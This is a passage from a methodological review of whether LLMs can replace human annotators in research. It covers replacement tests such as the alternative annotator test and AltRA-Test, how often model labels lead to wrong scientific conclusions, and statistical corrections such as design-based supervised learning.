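1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks what share of the remaining people chose that person's label, and what share chose the model's.
3. The researcher counts how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
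4. A t-test checks whether the model's figure is higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the model's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it matches at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts and a model label 100 items, and a researcher compares the model with expert A by how well each agrees with the other two experts. The model agrees better on 10 items, A agrees better on 14, and they tie on 76. The model therefore does at least as well as A on 86% of the items, and A does at least as well as the model on 90%. The observed gap is 4 percentage points, but with only 100 items the true gap could plausibly be as large as 12. A non-inferiority test checks whether the model is worse than A by no more than a chosen margin. The model passes with a margin of 0.2, or 20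 points, but fails with a margin of 0.1 because the true gap could plausibly exceed 10 points.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A model may fall further behind an expert than behind a crowdworker, mainly because replacing an expert saves more money. A hospital might want the opposite, because a wrong medical label can do more harm than a wrong restaurant rating. They advise researchers to consider the consequences of mistakes when choosing the margin, and suggest that in high-stakes fields a model should have to match more than half of the human annotators.

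Whether a model passes depends heavily on the choice of margin, so a reported pass means little unless the margin is given too. Among four models tested, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with a margin below 0.05.

### Results by dataset

The table shows how many models passed with zero-shot prompts. Only four of the six models could read images. All six date from 2024, so the pattern across tasks is more informative than the totals.

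| Task | Human annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate news | Trained annotators | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | Undergraduates | 2 of 4 |
| Relation between two words | Crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled volunteers | 2 of 6 |
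| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes (images) | Crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Models passed the test in 14 of 22 comparisons with crowdworkers but only 2 of 18 with experts, even though the margin for experts was twice as large. This is weak evidence that expert tasks are harder for models. The experts who rated summaries were researchers who had published on summarisation, and those who compared chatbots included the dataset's creators. None of the three tasks comes from medicine, law or finance.

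Some of the failures have other explanations. On the chatbot task, each item had only about two human labels and each expert had labelled about 82 items, so the test was based on little data. On the summaries, two models usually passed once their prompts included four labelled examples. The examples showed the models how generously the experts scored, which is a convention rather than knowledge.

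The skin lesions are the closest to medicine. All four models passed on the number of colours in a lesion and on whether it had a bluish glow, but none passed on asymmetry or irregular borders. The images and annotators were the same for all features, so the difference cannot be due to the field. A pass means that a model could replace an undergraduate annotator, but a dermatologist might have set a different standard.

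A model can also pass by almost always giving the most common label. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source text. Mistral-7B gave the top score to 97% and passed, although its scores correlated only 0.10 with the experts'. For skewed data like this, Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives more weight to items with rare labels.

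*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) describes a larger application, in which models scored students' answers in economics and medicine against 103 criteria. About 42% of the 5,787 combinations of criterion, model and prompt passed, and 90 criteria had at least one passing combination. But with about 56 combinations per criterion, some will pass by luck, so a grader who picks a passing combination should test it again on new answers.

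### When different people label different items

The alternative annotator test requires each person to label many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts, which was too few per person for the test to be informative.

The Statistical Turing Test, introduced in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), checks whether a model can join a group of annotators without noticeably changing how much they agree. It evaluates the whole group, but it still needs the same people to label every item. Because it is an equivalence test, a model fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much. This suits a researcher who wants a model to behave like a typical person, but it could rule out the best model for someone who only wants good labels.

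In November 2026, Omar and colleagues proposed AltRA-Test, which needs at least three human labels per item but does not use any information about who supplied them. It works by resampling:

1. Draw as many items as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the whole panel.
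3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Add the margin to the change in alpha.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R)

R is the human alpha, k is the number of labels in each panel, and k_c, which is three, is the panel size for which the researchers set c. With c = 0.1, a panel of three and a human alpha of 0.6, the margin is 0.1 × (3 / 3) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04, so alpha may fall from 0.60 to 0.56. If the human alpha were 0.9, the margin would be 0.01. Using panels of six instead of three would halve the margin, because replacing one label in six has about half the effect of replacing one in three.

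A model can fail the test even if it lowers agreement between annotators by less than the permitted margin. Three experts who rated summaries had an alpha of 0.60. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered alpha to 0.58 at best, which was within the permitted drop of 0.04, but it failed because the result varied too much between repetitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65 and passed.

Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 by simulating annotators on items whose correct labels they knew. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the people, and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the better models. On tasks with only two labels, which included many of the political science tasks, it accepted just 82% of the better models even with 200 items, so such tasks need larger samples.

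### Eighteen models and twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues then applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could process every format, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). With each model's best prompt for each dataset, they passed in 95 (47.3%).

The higher figure is probably optimistic, because it counts a model as passing if any of up to five methods worked. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 41.3% of pairs.

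Models that passed with all 300 items of a dataset typically needed only about 110 items to pass. This supports the advice to start with around 100 items, although the figure excludes models that failed with 300 items and might have passed with more.

One image dataset had independent gold labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. The human annotators were 94% accurate on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

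The researchers could also run the alternative annotator test on nine datasets, with a margin of 0.1. The table shows how many models passed each test with their best prompts.

| Dataset | Human alpha | AltRA-Test | Alternative annotator test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant star ratings | 0.72 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Naturalness of synthetic speech | 0.05 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
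| Quality of prompts | 0.37 | 8 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 4 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.71 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. For irony, the result depended almost entirely on which test was used. Nobody knows the correct labels for these datasets, so it is unclear which test was right. In the simulations, AltRA-Test accepted more good models at the same error rate, but its designers also built the simulations. Researchers should therefore choose a test and a margin before they see the results.

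### Does the domain predict passing?

None of the 20 datasets comes from medicine, law or finance, so the study cannot show whether models pass less often in those fields. No model passed on rating how lonely a writer sounds or judging whether a caption fits a photograph, whichever prompt the researchers used, even though both are general tasks that need no professional training.

People agreed very closely on both tasks, so only a tiny fall in alpha was permitted. On loneliness, even the best model lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.69, far more than the margin of 0.01. Three annotators who agree that closely on a five-point scale probably share a precise idea of each point, which the models' prompts may not have conveyed. Models can still succeed when human agreement is high. Three Gemini models were accurate enough to match the human alpha of 0.88 on the image dataset with gold labels.

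The specific question seems to be a better predictor than the field of whether a model passes the test, as the skin lesion results also suggest. Neither study ran the same test on expert and general tasks with similar human agreement, equally detailed codebooks and equally large samples, so neither can show whether professional knowledge also matters.

### The price of several expert labels

Both tests need at least three labels per item, which is a serious obstacle in fields where even one label is expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists and assumes five minutes per label, or about $42 a label. At that rate, three labels for each of 100 items would cost $12,500.

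The same money would buy one expert label for each of 300 items, so a project with only a few hundred items might as well have an expert label them all. One expert label for each of 5,000 items would cost about $208,000. The test would add only 6% to that cost if the model failed, and would save most of it if the model passed.

AltRA-Test makes labels easier to collect, although it does not reduce the number needed. Thirty physicians could label ten items each, so none would have to label all 100.

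A project with only one expert can use a variant of the alternative annotator test. The expert labels a sample, and the researcher checks whether the model or each of several non-experts comes closer to those labels. At the oncologists' rate, 100 expert labels would cost about $4,200. The variant helps a project decide whether a model or a non-expert should label the remaining items. It cannot show that the model is as good as a second expert, and weak non-experts make the model look better than it is.

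Carefully choosing which items people label can also reduce the cost of estimating how well a model's scores match theirs. Metric Match first has several other models score the whole collection. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the main model's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. People label only that subset. On 15 sets of human ratings, Unell and colleagues needed about a third fewer labels on average than with random samples to reach the same accuracy. For one medical dataset, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50 randomly sampled ones, saving $1,042.

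The advantage is an average over many trials. In a single trial, the chosen subset gave a better estimate than a random one only 54% of the time. Both replacement tests also assume a simple random sample, which a subset chosen this way is not, so a project cannot simply use it in either test.

### What a pass leaves open

Both tests use people as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the people and the model share, such as reading a codebook's unusual term in its everyday sense.

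Passing the test also means little when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that assigned labels at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. All seven models passed the test on the naturalness of synthetic speech, where the human alpha was 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement among the students who labelled judgements in TED talks would have fallen just below this threshold.

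Both tests also handle minority views poorly because they reward agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their scoring, the ideal annotator always gives the majority label. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views. A model that followed the large group usually passed, but a model that faithfully followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated.

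The researchers found a possible real case in 123 people's ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were. Four models passed when the researchers drew labels from everyone. They then ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. All these failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on a model makes it more likely to fail one by chance. The failures are a reason to collect more labels from those groups before replacing any annotators, but they are not firm evidence of bias.

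Passing AltRA-Test also does not make a model's labels safe for every statistical use. The test measures how much the labels change agreement across the whole sample, but does not check whether the model's errors are skewed in one direction or concentrated in one kind of text. A model whose bias is confined to a few texts, like GPT-5.2's on border control in the TikTok study, could therefore pass.

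## Research conclusions drawn from model labels

A bias can be too narrow for a replacement test to detect and still change the result of a study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether politicians of one party use hostile language more often than those of another, and has a model label 1,000 speeches from each. In truth, 20% of each party's speeches are hostile. The model labels party A's speeches perfectly. It also finds every hostile speech by party B, but it mistakes that party's blunt slang for hostility and wrongly labels 80 of its 800 non-hostile speeches as hostile. The study would then report that 28% of party B's speeches are hostile, compared with 20% of party A's.

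| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile speeches | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Speeches labelled hostile | 200 (20%) | 280 (28%) |

The labels are 96% accurate, yet the researcher would wrongly conclude that party B is more hostile. If the parties were equal, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 samples. Labelling more speeches would only make the false result look more certain. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* explains, errors related to the variable under study (here, the party) distort a regression however small the average error is.

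Errors that are equally common in two groups tend to make real differences between them look smaller. If 20% of party A's speeches and 30% of party B's were hostile, and the model got a random 10% of the labels wrong in each group, the measured rates would be 26% and 34%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10.

### 2,361 hypotheses tested twice

In 2025, Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, including the Zurich study of tweets and news. Eighteen models, from tiny open ones to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with several versions of each prompt, producing 13 million labels.

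The researchers then split the texts of each task into two groups, for example by the author's party or by whether a tweet contained the word "Trump", and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They ran each of 2,361 such tests with the human labels and again with the model labels. A difference counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Model labels could lead to four kinds of error:

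- False positive (Type I): the model labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not.
- Missed effect (Type II): the human labels show a significant difference and the model labels do not.
- Reversed effect (Type S): both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- Wrong size (Type M): both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

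The table gives the rates of the first three. The overall rate averages the error rate on hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and the error rate on those where they showed one.

| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
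| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The smallest Llama model did hardly better than random labels. Larger models missed and reversed far fewer effects, but their false positive rates were not much lower, and the rates for all 18 models were between 26% and 33%. Even when the conclusion was right, the size of the effect was often wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

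The 31% is not the chance that a given published result is wrong, because about half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits, some of which few researchers would test. These splits included long against short texts, texts with and without a common word, and random halves. Random halves should produce few false positives, because a model's errors can differ between them only by luck. Splits by keyword probably produce more, because a word that defines a group can also influence the model's label.

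The p-value cut-off also exaggerates some disagreements. A result with a p-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from model labels counts as a missed effect, although the two estimates may be nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the two estimates differed significantly, and found that they did in 58% to 66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, depending on the model. Since the best models gave a wrong conclusion 31% of the time, this suggests that they gave both a wrong conclusion and a clearly different estimate about a fifth of the time.

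### Published studies analysed again

Other researchers have reanalysed particular studies, which avoids the artificial hypotheses. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyses an education experiment in which pupils received themed lessons in science and social studies to improve their argumentative writing. Eight LLMs scored the same essays with the original rubric, and the estimated benefit of the lessons varied with the model.

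Yang (2025) reported that repeating the original analyses of political science studies with LLM labels gave highly variable estimates and often changed the studies' conclusions. The LLMs agreed more with the original labels on tasks where they agreed more with one another.

An estimate can still be wrong when models agree on it. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares estimates from several models with estimates from human labels. In data from a study by Foy-Sutherland, the models made similar errors, so switching models barely changed the estimated effect, but the generative models overestimated it. Checking the result with another LLM would therefore not have revealed the overestimate.

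Neither generative LLMs nor smaller classifiers were consistently closer to the results obtained with human labels. In data from Ballard and colleagues, labels from generative LLMs distorted the estimate and in one case reversed its sign, while a smaller classifier came close to the human-label result. In data from Trubowitz and Watanabe, the best generative LLM matched the human-label result, while the classifier RoBERTa overstated the effect.

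### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to find which features of a test predicted an error. The regression explained only 15% of the variation, and the table shows how much of that 15% each feature accounts for.

| Feature | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 57% |
| Which annotation task it was | 21% |
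| How far the result was from the significance threshold | 10% |
| The model's F1 on the task | 8% |
| Which model it was | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt had examples, and how detailed it was | about 0.1% |

The features that mattered most describe the result being tested more than the quality of the labels. Errors were most common near the 0.05 significance threshold. When human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, model labels produced a false positive in up to about 70% of cases. Researchers usually don't have the p-value from human labels, but a p-value just below 0.05 from model labels is also a warning sign, because false discoveries were most frequent there. A very small p-value is less worrying but does not rule out an error, as the example of the two parties shows.

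Accuracy still matters, despite the small share for F1. When F1 was below 0.5, the overall error rate was typically above 40%. But a high F1 gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one two-label task about essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. This F1 was weighted by how common each label was, so a model could do badly on a rare label and keep a high score.

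The tiny share for prompts is also easy to misread, because it covers only whether a prompt had examples and whether it was long or short, not its exact wording. F1 differed by more than 10 points on average between the best and worst wording of the same task.

Error rates differed widely between tasks, even within one project. With GPT-4o's labels, the error rate was 2% for detecting humour. On the Zurich texts, it was 7% for deciding whether news articles were relevant and 47% for deciding whether tweets from 2020 and 2021 were. The same team of students had set the gold labels for both. Each of these tasks had only 19 hypotheses, so the rates are imprecise, but a researcher who had tested the model only on the news articles could have been badly misled about the tweets.

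### Why human agreement did not predict the risk

Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation across tasks between human agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the rate of wrong conclusions. This seems to contradict the evidence from the 14 political science studies that models perform poorly on texts that people disagree on.

The two results are compatible because of how Baumann and colleagues prepared their data. Where they had the individual labels, they removed every text on which the annotators disagreed, so that they could treat the remaining labels as correct. After this filtering, average alpha was 0.91, and only five of the tasks with a known alpha scored below 1. The filtering removed most of the difficult texts and left little variation in agreement that could predict anything.

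| Task | Human alpha | Wrong conclusions with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness on Stack Exchange | 0.26 | 32% |
| Politeness on Wikipedia | 0.38 | 18% |
| Economic position in manifestos | 0.71 | 14% |
| Social position in manifestos | 0.75 | 30% |
| Policy area in manifestos | 0.86 | 38% |

Five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect human agreement to be only weakly related to false findings. Agreement indicates how many labels are debatable, while a false finding depends on whether the model's errors fall more heavily on one group. People might all agree that party B's slang is harmless, and the model could still mislabel it. A model could also do poorly on ambiguous texts without causing a false finding if both groups had the same number of them. High human agreement is therefore a good sign that a codebook is clear, but it does not show that a model's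 labels are safe to analyse.

On five tasks, models that did better on the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model can replace human annotators, mostly led to fewer wrong conclusions. But some models that passed the test still produced unreliable results.

### Choosing a model to get a result

A dishonest researcher could try many models and prompts and publish only the combination that gives the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 98% of the real differences, some combination made the difference disappear, and for 68% some combination reversed it. Using only the seven best models, a researcher could still get a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses.

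These figures are high partly because 18 models and at least five prompts per task give a researcher 90 or more attempts at each hypothesis. Even if each attempt had only a 5% chance of producing a false positive, at least one probably would. An honest researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the results "make sense" runs the same risk to a lesser degree.

Committing to a model and prompt in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever ones give the result they want, but only if they have not already tried them. A stricter proposal is to fix the prompt and analysis publicly, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody can have tested. In trials with 20 models, about 73% of successful manipulations would have failed to carry over to the next model. Even so, the new model's labels can still be biased.

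### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

Researchers can measure a model's bias by having people label a random sample of the texts, and then subtract it. Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and marks 3,000 of them (30%) as positive. People label 500 of the texts, chosen at random, and mark 125 (25%) as positive. On the same 500 texts, the model marked 155 (31%). It was six points too high in the sample, so the researcher takes six points off its figure for the whole collection:

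corrected share = 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

The human labels alone would have given 25%. The corrected figure is slightly lower because the model marked 31% of the sample as positive but only 30% of the collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many positive texts.

Replacing the model's labels with human ones only in the sample would barely help. The other 9,500 texts would keep their errors, so the model's 3,000 positives would fall by just 30, to 29.7% of the collection. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, false positives stayed at 30% to 38% whether researchers used model labels alone or mixed them with human ones in this way.

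Statisticians have developed several methods based on the subtraction above. Prediction-powered inference applies it to averages, regression coefficients and other estimates. It also calculates a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) that accounts for the uncertainty in the correction.

Design-based supervised learning gives every text a corrected value and then runs an ordinary regression on those values:

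Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ + (Sᵢ / π)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

This is the same correction that Nakamura and colleagues use to count ambiguous texts, applied to the labels themselves. Ŷᵢ is the model's label for text i and Yᵢ is the human label. Sᵢ again marks the texts in the sample, and π is 500 / 10,000 = 0.05 in the example. A sampled text that the model wrongly marked as positive gets the value 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and one wrongly marked as negative gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. The values are this large because each sampled text represents 20 texts in the collection, so they make sense only when added up. If the model marked 3,000 texts in the collection as positive, and in the sample it wrongly marked 40 as positive and missed 10, the total is 3,000 − 40 × 20 + 10 × 20 = 2,400, or 24% of the collection.

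This works even if the model is badly biased, or biased for only one group, as long as the human labels are right and every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a random sample of the speeches, the model would on average overcount hostility by eight points for party B and not at all for party A, and correcting for this would remove the false difference between the parties.

Confidence-driven inference tries to get more out of each human label. The model states how confident it is in every label, and a small program learns from the first human labels which answers are likely to be wrong. People then label more of those texts, and the method adjusts for the uneven sampling. A text with a 20% chance of selection stands for five texts, and one with a 2% chance stands for 50. The method also decides how much to rely on the model, using a number λ between 0 and 1. With a simple random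 sample, its estimate would be:

corrected share = human share + λ × (model's share of the collection − model's share of the sample)

With λ = 1, this gives 25% + (30% − 31%) = 24%, as before. With λ = 0, the model's labels have no effect and the estimate is 25%. The method chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. In its designers' tests on politeness, stance and bias in texts, it reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%.

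### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

How much a model adds to the human labels depends on how often it is wrong. In the example with 40 wrong positives and 10 missed cases, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the human labels alone. If the model had instead wrongly marked 110 of the 500 texts and missed 80, it would still have marked 31% of the sample and the corrected share would still be 24%, but the margin would be 5.2 points. Without a λ to reduce the model's influence, the estimate would then be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

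Baumann and colleagues found that confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially. But these corrections made missed and reversed effects more common, by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without a correction.

An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of model labels as if they were all correct, so even small differences look significant. A corrected analysis accounts for errors in those labels, and its precision depends heavily on how many texts people have labelled. If 100 human labels are split evenly between two groups, and about a quarter of the texts are positive, the difference between the groups has to be around 17 percentage points to be significant from the human labels alone. Accurate model labels can lower that figure, but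 they can't make 100 human labels as informative as 1,000.

Baumann and colleagues suggest mixing human and model labels without a correction when missing an effect is the greater danger, as in replications. This seems risky, because at least 30% of effects that do not exist would appear to replicate.

Across all the tasks, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%. This is surprising, because confidence-driven inference can set λ to 0 and use only the human labels. One explanation is that the datasets were small. None had more than about 10,000 texts, and in some cases the 1,000 human labels covered more than half of the collection, which left little for a model to add. An accurate model could be more useful with 500 human labels and a million texts. Another explanation is that the methods' mathematical guarantees depend on certain assumptions.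 *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) points out that it was unclear how the methods compare at the sample sizes researchers use.

The later reanalyses are more encouraging about bias, but they show the same drawback. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, design-based supervised learning brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the result from human labels, including the one whose sign had been reversed. The confidence intervals were wider when there were few human labels. Yang estimated that the correction needs 600 to 1,000 or more human labels to be worthwhile.

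### Whose labels count as the truth

All these error rates treat the human labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues object that when a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may have more than one defensible label, and comparing their labels doesn't show which is the case. Some conclusions counted as wrong may therefore be reasonable results of reading the codebook differently. Baumann and colleagues made this less likely in their tests by removing disputed texts, but real collections contain such texts, and the error rate on them could be higher or lower.

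The correction methods also assume that the human labels are correct. If the people who labelled the sample also mistook party B's slang for hostility, the sample would show no error and the corrected share would stay at 28%. For texts with no single right answer, a correction moves the estimate towards one group's reading, whereas the ambiguity-aware bounds give a range.

Results from human labels are also uncertain because they come from a limited number of texts. When Baumann and colleagues repeated their calculation to account for this, the overall error rates hardly changed, but GPT-4o's false positives rose from 20% to 31% and its missed effects became less common. The overall error rates are therefore more reliable than their breakdown into false positives and missed effects.

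Another limitation is that all 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models label the Zurich tweets much more accurately than the original ChatGPT did, and better labels should lead to fewer wrong conclusions. But false positives may not fall as quickly, since they were about as common with GPT-4o as with a model of one billion parameters. GPT-5.2's strong bias on comments about border control shows that a newer model can still make errors that depend on the subject of the text.

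### Medicine, law and finance

Few researchers seem to have run comparable tests in medicine, law or finance. The large comparison excluded fields such as legal reasoning, and the reanalyses cover politics and education. It is therefore unknown whether model labels lead to wrong conclusions more often in specialised fields.

However, the mechanism does not depend on the field. For example, the best models scored higher on English hospital reports about soft-tissue tumours than on Dutch ones. A study that used the models' labels to compare British and Dutch patients could find a difference in their tumours that came partly from the models' errors. The same could happen when comparing two hospitals whose doctors write in different styles, or company filings from before and after a change in reporting rules.

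Correcting the results is also more expensive in these fields. Oncologists' labels cost about $42 each, so labelling 1,000 reports would cost about $42,000. A sample of 100 may reveal a large bias in the model but would leave a wide margin of error around any corrected result.
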